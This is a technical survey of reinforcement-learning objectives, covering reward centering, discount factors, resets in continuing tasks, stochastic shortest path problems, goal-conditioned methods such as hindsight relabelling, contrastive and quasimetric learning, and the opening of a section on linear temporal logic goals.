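Reward centering keeps the discount factor in the algorithm but subtracts an estimate of the average reward from every reward. Naik and colleagues proposed it in 2024 for agents whose real goal is the highest average reward, so γ is only a setting. In temporal-difference learning, the error becomes

δ = r − ρ + γV(s′) − V(s).

Subtracting an accurate estimate ρ of the average reward r̄ from each reward removes the large constant r̄/(1−γ) from the values. If γ is below 1, the solution is still well defined when ρ is inaccurate. If ρ is too low by k, every value is too high by k/(1−γ), which doesn't change the ranking of actions. An ordinary discounted agent in effect has ρ fixed at zero.

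Naik and colleagues give two ways to estimate the average reward, ρ. Simple centering moves ρ a little towards each new reward. Value-based centering adds ηαδ to ρ after each step, as differential Q-learning does.

Simple centering is less reliable when the data come from a policy other than the one being evaluated. Naik and colleagues used a row of seven states in which leaving at the right end gives a reward of 7, leaving at the left end gives 1, and either exit returns the agent to the middle. The policy being evaluated goes left or right with equal probability and averages 0.25 per step. When the data came from a policy that went right 70% of the time, the simple estimate of the average reward settled at around 0.5. At γ = 0.99, that error of 0.25 shifts every value by 25, as much as not centering would. The value-based estimate came much closer to 0.25.

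However, value-based centering doesn't remove the whole constant. In the three-state loop from the section on average reward, with γ = 0.99 and η = 1, ρ settles at 0.997 instead of 1. The values are 1.34, −0.67 and 0.33, compared with about 100 each without centering.

Naik and colleagues tested Q-learning with value-based centering on the queueing task with ten servers. The table compares the constant r̄/(1−γ), where r̄ is the best average reward, about 2.7, with the size of the values each agent had learned for states it visited in the last tenth of training.

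| γ | Constant for r̄ = 2.7 | Learned values, centered | Learned values, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 0.17 | 4.8 |
| 0.8 | 13.5 | 0.17 | 13.0 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 0.12 | 26.6 |
| 0.99 | 270 | 0.42 | 268 |
| 0.999 | 2,700 | 0.51 | 1,434 |

At γ = 0.999, the ordinary agent had learned only about half of the constant by the end of training.

Centered Q-learning did as well as or better than ordinary Q-learning at every γ. Ordinary Q-learning got worse at high γ, while the centered version kept improving up to γ = 1 for a wide range of η. Naik and colleagues picked the best step size for each version at each γ and scored both by average reward. They also tried adding a constant between −8 and 8 to every reward, which changed how ordinary Q-learning behaved but had little effect on the centered version.

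In two other small tasks, moving a puck to changing targets and balancing a pendulum, performance without centering rose and then fell as γ increased, while performance with centering didn't fall. In a third task, catching falling fruit, ordinary Q-learning performed well with high γ until the experimenters subtracted 2 from every reward.

Centering doesn't suit episodic tasks. If an agent gets a reward of -1 on every step until it reaches a goal, subtracting the average makes every reward zero, so the agent has no incentive to reach the goal.

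### Twenty-one larger tasks

*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) tested centering on a much larger scale, with 15 continuing tasks built from Mujoco and six from Atari. Five of the Mujoco tasks never reset, five reset when the robot falls or flips over, and five let the agent choose when to reset. The Atari games restart when the player loses every life.

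The algorithms were DDPG, TD3 (a refinement of DDPG), SAC, PPO and DQN (Q-learning with a neural network). The table shows how much value-based centering increased each algorithm's lead over a random policy. The medians are calculated from results on individual tasks.

| Algorithm | Mujoco, mean | Mujoco, median | Atari, mean | Atari, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 51% | 10% | – | – |
| TD3 | 22% | 11% | – | – |
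| SAC | 158% | 3% | 22% | 14% |
| PPO | 9% | 4% | 19% | 13% |
| DQN | – | – | 11% | 10% |

SAC's mean of 158% comes almost entirely from Swimmer without resets, where its lead grew by 2,273%. Its mean on the other 14 Mujoco tasks was 7%. Large gains were more consistent across algorithms on Humanoid with automatic resets: 103% for DDPG, 110% for TD3, 58% for SAC and 13% for PPO. Wan and colleagues conclude that centering improved or maintained performance everywhere, but PPO lost 14% on the game Seaquest, the worst result.

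Wan and colleagues scored both versions of each algorithm by the average reward over the whole of training, and reported the best setting for each version. They tried the ordinary algorithms with a γ of 0.99 or 0.999, and the centered ones with those values and 1.0, each with five step sizes for ρ. They tested no γ below 0.99. The centered version of each algorithm had 15 combinations and the ordinary version had two, so some of the smaller gains may come from the wider search.

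In the experiments by Naik and colleagues, a very high γ at most slowed learning once the rewards were centered. But on these larger tasks, Wan and colleagues found that final performance often still declined at high γ, though much less sharply than without centering. The table shows how each algorithm's lead over a random policy changes when γ rises from 0.99 to 0.999. The first two columns of figures are averages over the five Mujoco tasks with automatic resets, and the last two are for an Ant that never resets.

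| Algorithm | Automatic resets, ordinary | Automatic resets, centered | Ant without resets, ordinary | Ant without resets, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | −25% | −1% | −47% | −10% |
| TD3 | −16% | −3% | −60% | −66% |
| SAC | −22% | 0% | −41% | −41% |
| PPO | −32% | −6% | −21% | −19% |

With resets, centering recovers most of the lost performance. Without them, it helps DDPG but does almost nothing for the other three algorithms. Wan and colleagues note that none of the algorithms learned to control this Ant well even at γ = 0.99, and suggest that a longer horizon makes an already unsolved task harder. A large constant in the values therefore explains only part of the difficulty with a high γ, and engineers may still need to tune γ after centering.

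The benefit of centering is clearer when rewards are shifted. Adding 100 to every reward ruined the performance of nearly all the algorithms without centering. On Humanoid with automatic resets, DDPG did worse than a random policy after the shift. With centering, its advantage over the random policy shrank by only 3%.

Simple centering also worked surprisingly well, even for algorithms that learn from stored experience, where its estimate of the average reward should in theory be wrong. Value-based centering worked better overall. Subtracting the mean value of a fixed set of reference states gave mixed results.

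### What resets contribute

Most benchmarks restart the robot after a fixed number of steps, which a factory or a warehouse can't do. Wan and colleagues measured the effect of resets by adding random ones to the five tasks that had none, with a probability of 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001 per step. With the best of these rates, SAC's lead over a random policy rose by 150% on Ant, 201% on a task in which a humanoid must stand up, and 1,384% on Swimmer. PPO's lead rose by 34%, 13% and 9% on the same tasks. Resets made little difference on the task of pushing an object to a target.

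These figures probably overstate the benefit to learning. Each policy was scored on the version of the task it trained on, so a reset could raise the score just by moving the robot out of a bad position. Picking the best of three reset rates also raises the reported scores.

Wan and colleagues plotted the states the agents visited and found two explanations for the apparent need for resets. In the standing task, an agent without resets stayed for long periods in a small, low-scoring region that it could have left. On Swimmer, the angle of the robot's front segment drifted to about −50 radians, roughly eight full turns, so the network kept receiving input values that were new to it. They then wrapped the angles so that equivalent positions had the same value. Without any resets, this raised the lead over a random policy by 1,608% for DDPG, 347% for TD3 and 1,027% for SAC. Much of the apparent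 need for resets on Swimmer therefore came from how the task's states were represented.

Letting the agent decide when to reset often worked about as well as automatic resets, but on Humanoid every algorithm did considerably worse. DDPG averaged a reward of 4.1 per step there, below the 4.6 that a random policy gets with automatic resets.

Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, studied the exploration problem with a version of SAC that uses simple centering and keeps γ below 1. A two-jointed arm received a reward of 100 each time it reached a target, and the target then moved. SAC learned the task when the arm was reset every 50 steps. Without resets, most runs failed or learned much more slowly, and the arm often stayed still or got stuck at the limit of its range.

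Two changes restored the lost performance in simulation. One normalises the signals inside the critic, so that a few states don't get far higher values than the rest. The other compares the average reward of successive 100-step blocks and makes the policy more random whenever the average doesn't improve. On a real robot arm, with one run per method, the extra randomness worked, but normalising the critic led to emergency stops.

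### Higher average reward, lower return

Farrahi and Mahmood also found a case in which an agent did well on average reward but poorly on episodic return. They trained ordinary SAC and their continuing version on Hopper, with the usual resets for both. In most runs, continuing SAC earned a higher average reward, but its episodic returns stayed below 1,000, about what the robot would get by standing still.

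The cause was the reward function. At each step, Hopper gives a reward of 1 if the robot is still up, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Continuing SAC had learned to dive forward, fall, get put back on its feet and dive again, because diving is faster than hopping. Suppose hopping earns 3 per step for 1,000 steps, and diving earns 4 per step but ends in a fall after 100. Hopping then has a return of 3,000 and diving has a return of 400, although diving has the higher average reward per step.

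In an episodic task, the constant reward of 1 discourages falling, because a fall stops that reward. In a continuing task, the reward resumes after the reset, so it hardly affects which policy is best. Farrahi and Mahmood removed this constant and added a penalty of 500 for each fall. In the example, the penalty would average 5 per step for the diving robot, more than the reward it otherwise receives.

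After this change, continuing SAC did as well as ordinary SAC on Hopper, measured by the original episodic return. The two algorithms also performed about equally on Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid after similar changes. Continuing SAC was less sensitive to γ, especially near 1. The earlier Hopper result therefore shows the risk of reusing episodic reward functions, not a failure of the average-reward algorithm, which did find a policy with a higher average reward. But the results on the modified tasks don't suggest that it learns better policies than ordinary SAC on standard benchmarks.

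Wan and colleagues saw a milder version of the same behaviour. On Humanoid with a reset cost of 10, SAC averaged a reward of 8.0 per step after training on the continuing task and 6.2 after training on the episodic one. In 10,000 steps, the continuing policy fell about 164 times and the episodic policy about once. Both scores come from the continuing task, which favours the policy that trained on it.

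The falls weren't necessary for the higher reward. In a separate test, raising the reset cost from 1 to 100 cut SAC's falls on Humanoid from 215 to 2, while its average reward, excluding that cost, stayed at 7.6. On Ant, the higher cost lowered the average reward for three of the four algorithms. Much like γ, the reset cost is part of the objective but also affects how well the algorithm learns.

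### Changing what the critic learns

Estimating the average reward from temporal-difference errors can go wrong in a large network. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, Rojas and Lee (2026) trace this to a difference between two interpretations of the error. The first, which is the usual one, is the target minus the current prediction. The second is the change in the prediction after the update, divided by the step size. The two are identical when the predictions are stored in a table. In a linear model with a single sample per update, the second equals the first multiplied by the sum of the squared inputs, so it is five times as large when the inputs are 1 and 2. No simple formula relates the two in a deep network.

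This matters because the proof for differential Q-learning relies on ρ rising and falling with the values in the table. In a network, only updating ρ with the change in the predictions preserves that link. On the Atari game Breakout, the average-reward estimate could diverge when Rojas and Lee updated it with the usual error, but it stayed stable when they used the change in the predictions. This update also gave better scores early in training. For reward centering on Pong, both updates were stable, and using the change in the predictions gave higher scores. Each result comes from a single game, and the scores come from eight runs per method.

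In *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rojas and Lee, 2025), the agent learns the whole long-run distribution of rewards per step instead of only its mean. It estimates a set of quantiles, such as the level that 90% of rewards fall below. For the τ-quantile, the estimate rises by ατ when a reward is at or above it and falls by α(1−τ) when a reward is below it. The mean of the quantile estimates serves as ρ.

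The mean of the quantiles approaches the true average reward only as the number of quantiles grows without limit. If an agent receives 100 once every 1,000 steps and nothing otherwise, its average reward is 0.1, but ten evenly spaced quantiles would all be 0, so their mean would be 0 too. On a two-state problem and a pendulum, the method performed about as well as ordinary differential algorithms. Its benefit so far is the extra information it gives about how rewards vary.

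Another way to remove the constant is to learn only differences between values. *Relative Value Learning* (Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling, 2026) trains a critic to predict V(s) − V(s′) for pairs of states, so any constant cancels. The method keeps γ below 1, and its convergence proof uses the same contraction argument as ordinary discounted learning. In the experiments, the critic multiplies the difference between two states' internal representations by a set of weights. This is the same as subtracting two ordinary value estimates, so the method mainly changes the training target rather than what the network can represent.

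With this critic, PPO scored higher than standard PPO on 30 of 49 Atari games. The results varied widely between games. PPO with the new critic scored about 139,000 on Video Pinball, compared with 37,000 for standard PPO, but only 1,200 on Centipede, compared with 4,400. All of these are average game scores late in training, but the scores for standard PPO come from the 2017 PPO paper. Höftmann and colleagues used one set of hyperparameters for all the games and did not tune γ separately for each method, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the new critic tolerates a longer horizon.

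## Reaching a goal as the objective

Some tasks are easier to specify by their result than by a reward for each step. A designer can set a robot arm the goal of putting a lid on a box without deciding what each movement is worth. But the designer still has to choose what makes one way of reaching the goal better than another, and different criteria can lead to different behaviour.

### Three objectives that disagree

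An agent can maximise the probability that it ever reaches the goal, minimise the expected number of steps it takes to get there, or maximise the expected discounted value of a reward of 1 on arrival. The discounted objective is the expected value of γᵀ, where γ is the discount factor, T is the number of steps taken, and runs that never reach the goal count as 0.

Suppose route A always takes 50 steps and route B takes either 1 step or 150, with equal chance. Route B is slower on average, at 75.5 steps. But at γ = 0.95, route A is worth 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077, while route B is worth about 0.475, nearly all of it from the one-step runs. At γ = 0.999, A is worth 0.951 and B 0.930, so the agent takes A. The agent's choice switches just above γ = 0.99, so at the common setting of 0.99, B is still worth very slightly more.

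The discounting agent prefers B at low γ because γᵀ falls steeply at first and then levels off. At γ = 0.95, arriving after 50 steps instead of 1 lowers γᵀ by 0.87, but arriving after 150 instead of 50 lowers it by only another 0.08. The agent will therefore risk a very late arrival for a chance of an early one, whether or not the designer would. Taking that risk makes sense if 1−γ is the actual probability of stopping at each step.

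Both routes always reach the goal, so ranking them by probability of arrival gives a tie. A third route, C, takes 10 steps but ends in an inescapable pit one time in 20.

| Objective | Route A | Route B | Route C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of arrival | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | A or B |
| Expected steps | 50 | 75.5 | infinite | A |
| Discounted reward, γ = 0.95 | 0.077 | 0.475 | 0.569 | C |
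| Discounted reward, γ = 0.99 | 0.605 | 0.606 | 0.859 | C |
| Discounted reward, γ = 0.999 | 0.951 | 0.930 | 0.941 | A |

Route C has an infinite expected number of steps because an agent in the pit never reaches the goal and its steps keep adding up. A designer could avoid the infinity by ending the run in the pit and adding D steps to the total. Route C would then have an expected total of 10 + 0.05D steps, which is lower than route A's for any D below 800, so the designer would have to decide how bad the pit is.

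When γ is close enough to 1, γᵀ is about 1 − (1−γ)T. The discounted objective then ranks policies by their probability of reaching the goal and breaks ties by the expected number of steps in the runs that reach it. For these three routes, this ranking holds only above γ = 0.9987, an effective horizon of about 780 steps, although the best route takes 50 steps.

### The stochastic shortest path problem

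The task of reaching a goal at the lowest expected total cost, with no discounting, is known as the stochastic shortest path problem. If every step costs 1, the total cost is the number of steps. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, worked out when it has a well-behaved solution. They call a policy proper if it is certain to reach the goal eventually from every state. With finitely many states and actions, they require that

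- the agent stays at the goal once it arrives and pays nothing there,
- at least one policy is proper, and
- every policy that isn't proper has an infinite expected cost from at least one state.

When every step costs 1, the third condition always holds, because an agent that might never reach the goal takes an infinite number of steps in expectation. The designer then only has to check that some policy is sure to reach the goal. Earlier work, beginning with Eaton and Zadeh's study of how to intercept a randomly moving target, assumed that costs were never negative. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis also allow negative costs, so the agent can collect rewards on the way.

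Under these conditions, the lowest expected cost W(s) from each state is the only solution of

W(s) = min [c(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) W(s′)], with W = 0 at the goal,

where c(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s. Updating any starting guess repeatedly with this equation leads to the right answer, and some proper policy is optimal. These are the main benefits of discounting, and here the agent gets them without γ.

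The updates needn't be a contraction, though. In one of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's examples, the agent can stay where it is for a cost of 1 or go to the goal for a cost of 2. Each update replaces a guess W with the smaller of 1 + W and 2. Guesses of −10 and −5 become −9 and −4, so the gap between them doesn't shrink. Both guesses still reach the correct value of 2, after 12 and 7 rounds, because each round of staying adds a cost of 1.

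If staying has zero cost, this argument fails. The update then replaces W with the smaller of W and 2, so every number up to 2 solves the equation and a guess of −10 never changes. The lowest-cost policy is to stay forever and never reach the goal. Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, study such cases in general and find that the lowest cost may not satisfy the Bellman equation. *The Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2017) recovers part of the theory. It allows zero-cost loops as long as the agent can reach the goal from every state and no loop has a negative cost, and linear programming then solves the problem in polynomial time.

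### One policy for many goals

A goal-conditioned policy takes the desired goal as an extra input, so one neural network can learn to reach many goals. The value function also takes the goal as an input, so Q(s, a, g) is the value of action a in state s when the goal is g. The goal often specifies only part of a state. For a robot that moves cubes, it might specify the positions of the cubes but not of the arm.

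A common reward is −1 on every step until the agent reaches the goal and 0 when it does. This is easy to specify but hard to learn from, because an agent that never reaches the goal gets −1 whatever it does. Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, get around this by treating a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at another:

1. The agent picks a goal, acts for one episode and stores every step.
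2. For each stored step, the algorithm picks some extra goals from the states the agent actually reached.
3. It makes a copy of the step for each extra goal and recalculates the reward.
4. It trains the policy and the value estimates on both the originals and the copies.

For example, an agent in a corridor starts at square 0, aims for square 10 and gets only as far as square 4. Its move from square 3 to square 4 earned −1. In a copy with square 4 as the goal, the same move earns 0, so the agent learns how to get from 3 to 4. It then learns from copies of the earlier moves how to get to square 3 and beyond. The copies are valid data because the goal affects only the reward, while the result of a move depends on the state and the action. The method needs an algorithm that can learn from another policy's experience, such as DQN or DDPG, and these algorithms normally discount rewards.

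*ACDER* (2020) lists the four choices of extra goal that Andrychowicz and colleagues tried: the last state of the episode, a later state in the same episode, any state in the episode, and any state seen in training. Later states from the same episode worked best, with four or eight copies of each step. With four copies, 80% of the training data have a substituted goal.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also found that agents using this method learned better from a plain reward for reaching the goal than from a reward for getting closer to it. A reward for closeness is usually a compromise, since the designer wants the agent to reach the goal. The substituted goals also form a kind of curriculum, because early in training they are ones an unskilled agent can reach, and they get harder as the agent improves.

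The method has trouble with distant goals. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that the probability of reaching a goal by chance falls exponentially with its distance, so the agent may learn only from failures. It learns to reach nearby states, and the network has to generalise from these to the real goal.

Substituting goals can also mislead the agent when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose pressing a button opens a door one time in ten. In the copies whose goal is the open door, pressing the button always works, because the copies of the nine failed attempts have other goals. An agent that learns mainly from such copies will overestimate how often the button opens the door.

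### Learning which states follow which

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, turn the same idea into a complete algorithm that needs no reward. Contrastive learning trains a network to tell pairs of items that belong together from random pairs. Here, each pair consists of a step the agent took and a state it may have reached later:

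1. The algorithm draws a state s and an action a from stored experience.
2. It draws a random number of steps, with a mean of 1/(1−γ), and looks up the state the agent reached that many steps later. This state and the original step form a true pair.
3. It forms a false pair by combining the step with a future state drawn from elsewhere in the data.
4. It trains a score f(s, a, g) to be high for true pairs and low for false ones.
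5. It trains the policy to choose actions that have a high score for the goal.

The score is the dot product of two learned vectors, one for the state and action and one for the goal.

The discount factor enters in the second step. Write p(g | s, a) for the probability that the state in a true pair is g, and p(g) for the same probability in a false pair. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, the best possible classifier gives odds of p(g | s, a) to p(g) that a pair is true. The score is the logarithm of these odds:

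f(s, a, g) = log [p(g | s, a) / p(g)].

Because of how the algorithm draws the number of steps, p(g | s, a) weights later visits less:

p(g | s, a) = (1−γ) Σ γᵗ P(the agent is at g after t steps).

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that this equals an ordinary discounted action value, where the reward is (1−γ) times the probability of being at the goal on the next step. Dividing by p(g) doesn't change which action is best, because p(g) is the same for every action.

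The contrastive agent therefore makes the same choice between routes A and B as any other discounting agent. If it stays at the goal once it arrives, the discounted probability of being there by route A is (1−γ)(γ⁵⁰ + γ⁵¹ + …) = γ⁵⁰. At γ = 0.95, the discounted probabilities are again 0.077 for A and 0.475 for B. If the goal makes up a tenth of the states in false pairs, the scores are −0.26 for A and 1.56 for B, so the agent takes route B.

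Contrastive learning handles the button correctly because it draws true pairs from all ten attempts, only one of which leads to an open door. But the score reflects where the agent's past behaviour led, averaged over all the goals it was pursuing, and this can differ from where the best policy would lead. To prove that each round of training improves the policy, Eysenbach and colleagues had to discard steps that the agent would have been much more or less likely to take if it had been aiming for the state it reached. Their guarantee allows a loss of up to 2γε/(1−γ), where ε sets how strict this filter is. With finitely many states the objective is at most 1, so at γ = 0.99 the guarantee is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.005. The filter sometimes hurt performance, and they left it out of the main experiments.

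In those experiments, the method beat hindsight relabelling on most simulated robot tasks. It was the only method to solve the hardest task, moving an object from one bin to another, when the agent received exact positions instead of images. A method that explicitly models future states did better at steering a four-legged robot through a U-shaped maze, where the goal was just a pair of coordinates.

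### Learning distances

Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, remove γ from the objective altogether. They learn the lowest total cost of getting from any state to any other, which behaves like a distance. In particular, it obeys the triangle inequality:

d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z).

The best route from x to z can't cost more than the best route through y, since going through y is one of the options. Unlike an ordinary distance, the cost may depend on direction, since driving up a hill can take longer than driving down. Mathematicians call such a distance a quasimetric. Wang, Torralba and colleagues prove that the lowest costs between states in any goal-reaching problem form a quasimetric, and that every quasimetric gives the lowest costs in some such problem.

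Their algorithm learns distances with a network whose outputs obey the triangle inequality by construction. The algorithm maximizes the distances between random pairs of states, while keeping the distance across each observed step no greater than that step's cost. They compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, where the shortest chain limits how far apart the objects can get.

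For example, suppose the agent has seen a step of length 1 from x to y, a step of length 1 from y to z, and a direct step of length 5 from x to z. The triangle inequality limits d(x, z) to at most 2, and pulling the states apart raises it to exactly 2. The agent finds the shorter route by combining steps it may never have taken in a row. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the method provably recovers every distance up to a small, mostly proportional error.

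The proof and the algorithm assume that each action has only one possible result. If the agent has ever seen route B's lucky one-step run, the constraint for that step limits the distance to 1, and the algorithm treats the lucky result as one it can always choose. It would therefore pick route B over route A. An agent that discounts with a low γ makes the same mistake, which raising γ can fix, but this algorithm has no γ to raise.

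The implementation still has a setting much like γ. Pulling states apart without limit made training slow, so the algorithm puts less weight on distances that are already large. Wang, Torralba and colleagues compare this to the effect of the discount factor in Q-learning.

They tested the method on a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. They divided the car's positions and speeds into a 160-by-160 grid so that they could calculate the true distances. Given data from a random policy, only their method accurately recovered the pattern of these distances. Adding the triangle inequality to Q-learning helped but missed the fine details, probably because Q-learning's intermediate estimates don't obey the inequality. On a set of maze tasks with fixed data, the new method scored at least 37% higher than the best alternative.

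### Hard exploration in short episodes

*A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that an agent can learn from a goal alone. Its contrastive agent received one example of the desired final state and no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals. The agent pursued this goal in every episode, although its training still used many other states as goals.

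Three of the four tasks required a robot arm to put a lid on a box, move a block to another bin or insert a peg into a hole, and the fourth was a spiral maze. A random policy never succeeded in 600,000 episodes of each arm task or 400,000 episodes of the maze. The contrastive agent first succeeded after an average of 3,197 episodes with the lid, 9,329 with the block, 15,895 with the peg and 11,724 in the maze. It also did better than a version that practised on goals people had chosen, ranging from easy to hard.

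The agent learned to move its hand, then to push the object and then to pick it up, long before its first success. The result is surprising because one might expect the agent's scores for a state it has never seen to be meaningless. Liu and colleagues have no theory of why the method works. The learned representation seems to matter, and training the policy only on the single goal made the results worse.

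However, these tasks test exploration more than long horizons. The step counts for the random policy imply episodes of about 125 steps for the arm and 100 for the maze, which are short enough for an ordinary discount factor to handle easily. Liu and colleagues also include γ in the objective, but they report the share of episodes in which the agent gets close to the goal, which is the probability of arriving within a deadline.

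### Deeper networks

Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, kept the contrastive method and made its networks much deeper than the two to five layers usually used in reinforcement learning. They compared 4 layers with up to 64 on ten simulated tasks and counted how many of the 1,000 steps in an episode the agent spent near its goal. The table shows six of the tasks.

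| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm pushes an object (easy version) | 308 | 762 |
| Four-legged robot, big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Four-legged robot, longest U-shaped maze | 1 | 61 |
| Humanoid, open ground | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The humanoid's score in the big maze rose about a thousandfold, but the humanoid still spent only 6% of the episode near the goal. In the U-shaped maze, its score kept rising with networks of 256 and 1,024 layers. The largest network took 134 hours to train, compared with about 3 for the smallest. The deep contrastive agent beat all the alternatives on eight of the ten tasks, while SAC did about as well as it did in the two humanoid mazes.

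These gains came without a longer effective horizon, since every run used γ = 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps, although the score counted all 1,000 steps equally. In one maze, a wall forced the agent to start by moving away from the goal. The 4-layer network rated positions by their straight-line distance to the goal, while the 64-layer network's ratings followed the path around the wall. The 4-layer agent therefore failed at least partly because its network didn't represent the maze correctly, and a higher γ alone would not have fixed that.

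Deeper networks were also better at combining short trips into longer ones. In one experiment, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues trained agents only on goals up to 3 units away, then tested them on goals up to about 6 units away, around a wall. Agents with 4 layers reached only the nearest of these goals, while agents with 64 layers sometimes reached the farthest.

Depth helped much less with other algorithms. SAC and TD3 gained nothing from more than 4 layers, with or without hindsight relabelling. The benefit of depth also depended on the agent collecting its own data. When a shallow network did the exploring, a deep network trained on the same data did no better than a shallow one. With fixed datasets, going from 4 to 64 layers sharply reduced the contrastive method's performance in two of three environments.

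### Long tasks with a billion steps of data

Offline learning, which means learning from a fixed dataset, removes the problem of exploration, so it can show whether long tasks are hard for other reasons. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for offline goal-reaching, with 85 datasets from eight types of environment. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) uses very hard tasks from this benchmark, with up to a billion steps of data generated for each, about a thousand times the usual amount.

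In one task, a robot arm must rearrange eight cubes. In two others, it must solve a puzzle with 20 or 24 buttons, where pressing one button also changes its neighbours. In the fourth, a humanoid must cross a giant maze. The data come from scripted robots moving cubes, pressing buttons or walking around at random. All the methods that learn values used γ = 0.999 on these tasks, which gives an effective horizon of 1,000 steps.

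Park and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the way errors build up in temporal-difference learning. Each estimate copies part of its value from the estimate for the next state, including its errors. Information about a goal 1,000 steps away passes through 1,000 such copies. They isolate this effect in an artificial task, a combination lock with up to 4,096 positions. The agent chooses between two actions, and the right one moves it forward while the wrong one sends it back to the start.

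The experiment used γ = 1 and data that covered every position evenly, which ruled out discounting and exploration as causes. Ordinary DQN still did much worse as the lock got longer, and its errors grew with distance from the goal. A version that summed 64 real rewards before bootstrapping from an estimate did much better. On the longest lock, this cuts the number of bootstrapping steps from 4,096 to 64. Bigger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

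Two changes can shorten the chain on the robot tasks. One is to add up 25 or 50 real rewards before copying an estimate, as in the lock. The other is to split the policy in two, so that one part picks a subgoal 25 or 50 steps ahead and the other chooses actions to reach it. Park and colleagues combined both ideas in SHARSA, which proposes 32 subgoals similar to those in the data, picks the one with the highest estimated value and then imitates recorded behaviour to reach it. A variant, double SHARSA, also uses estimated values to choose individual actions.

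The table shows the success rates with a billion steps of data. Behavioural cloning means copying the recorded actions without learning any values.

| Method | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Contrastive learning | 0% | 19% | 12% |
| SAC with cloning | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| SAC with cloning, many rewards per copy | 0% | 71% | 36% |
| Behavioural cloning with subgoals | 27% | 5% | 4% |
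| SHARSA | 21% | 96% | 71% |
| Double SHARSA | 16% | 98% | 72% |

In the maze, using more rewards per copy raised SAC's success rate from 5% to 82%, measured a fifth of the way through training. Contrastive learning, which doesn't copy estimates, averaged 62% at that point, but its results varied greatly between runs.

None of these changes lowers γ, so distant rewards count as much as before, but the agent's estimates pass through fewer steps. A long effective horizon and a long chain of estimates are therefore separate problems, although a low γ hides both.

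The evidence for this explanation is strongest for the lock and the buttons, and less clear for the cubes. Behavioural cloning with subgoals did best on the cubes without learning any values, and SHARSA's success rate there fell from 36% with 100 million steps of data to 21% with a billion. Ordinary methods did well with two cubes or 16 buttons, but adding objects makes a task more complicated as well as longer. Park and colleagues tried nine other remedies, including networks with 591 million parameters, and none worked as well across the tasks. None of these remedies involved changing the discount factor γ, so the experiments don't show how much that would have helped.

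Researchers have since used the same benchmark without goal-conditioned policies. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) fixes one goal for each task, relabels the data with rewards for that goal and ends the episode when the agent reaches it. Its standard set has 50 such tasks. This setup tests whether an agent can solve long tasks from fixed data, but not whether one policy can reach many goals.

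### What a goal leaves out

A goal that describes a complete state usually includes more than the designer needs. If the goal is a photograph of a lid on a box, the agent may also try to match the position of the arm. Designers therefore specify only the features that matter. For the cube task, for example, Park and colleagues used only the positions of the cubes. *GCHR* (2025) writes this as a function φ that maps each state to the goal it satisfies, and replaces the original goals with goals of the form φ(s). Someone still has to choose φ and, in continuous spaces, usually also how close the agent must get, since it will never match a position exactly.

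Anything the designer leaves out of φ doesn't affect the agent's score. If one route breaks a vase and another is one step longer, an agent that minimises expected steps breaks the vase. The experiments include mild examples. The 4-layer humanoids fell or threw themselves towards the target, and a 256-layer humanoid vaulted over a maze wall instead of walking around it. During training, the arm in Liu and colleagues' experiments flipped the lid over and knocked the peg against the box. None of this counted against the agents, because their objective depended only on whether and when they were at the goal.

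Requiring an intact vase as part of the goal would help only if the damage were still visible at the end. It wouldn't stop the agent from frightening somebody on the way. The stochastic shortest path problem is more flexible because it allows a separate cost for every action in every state. A designer could make breaking the vase as costly as 500 steps, but would then be writing a reward function again, which is the work a simple goal was supposed to avoid.

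This objective also suits tasks without an end poorly. The factory machine from the first section has no final state to reach, and keeping it in good condition at all times may not be worth the cost of repairs. Repeated trips are easier to handle. If a robot gets a reward of 1 for each delivery and immediately starts the next, its long-run average reward is 1 divided by the expected number of steps per trip, or 0.02 for route A and about 0.013 for route B. Maximising the average reward therefore gives the same answer as minimising the expected number of steps.

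Other continuing tasks depend on the order of events. A guard robot might have to keep visiting two rooms in turn and never enter a third. No single state satisfies this requirement, but a logical formula about the whole sequence of states can express it.

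## Goals written as logical formulas

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for stating requirements on an endless sequence of events. An LTL formula combines basic statements, such as "the robot is at the charger", using "and", "not" and a few time operators. F means "eventually", G means "always", and X means "from the next step". The agent maximizes the probability that its whole future satisfies the formula, so the designer doesn't have to assign a reward to each step.

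For example, a robot might have to visit the charger again and again and never enter the stairwell. The formula is

G F charger ∧ G ¬stairwell,

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". F charger holds at a given step if the robot is at the charger then or at any later time. G F charger requires this at every step, so there is always another visit to come. The guard robot from the previous section needs only a slightly longer formula: G F (room 1 ∧ X F room 2) ∧ G ¬room 3.

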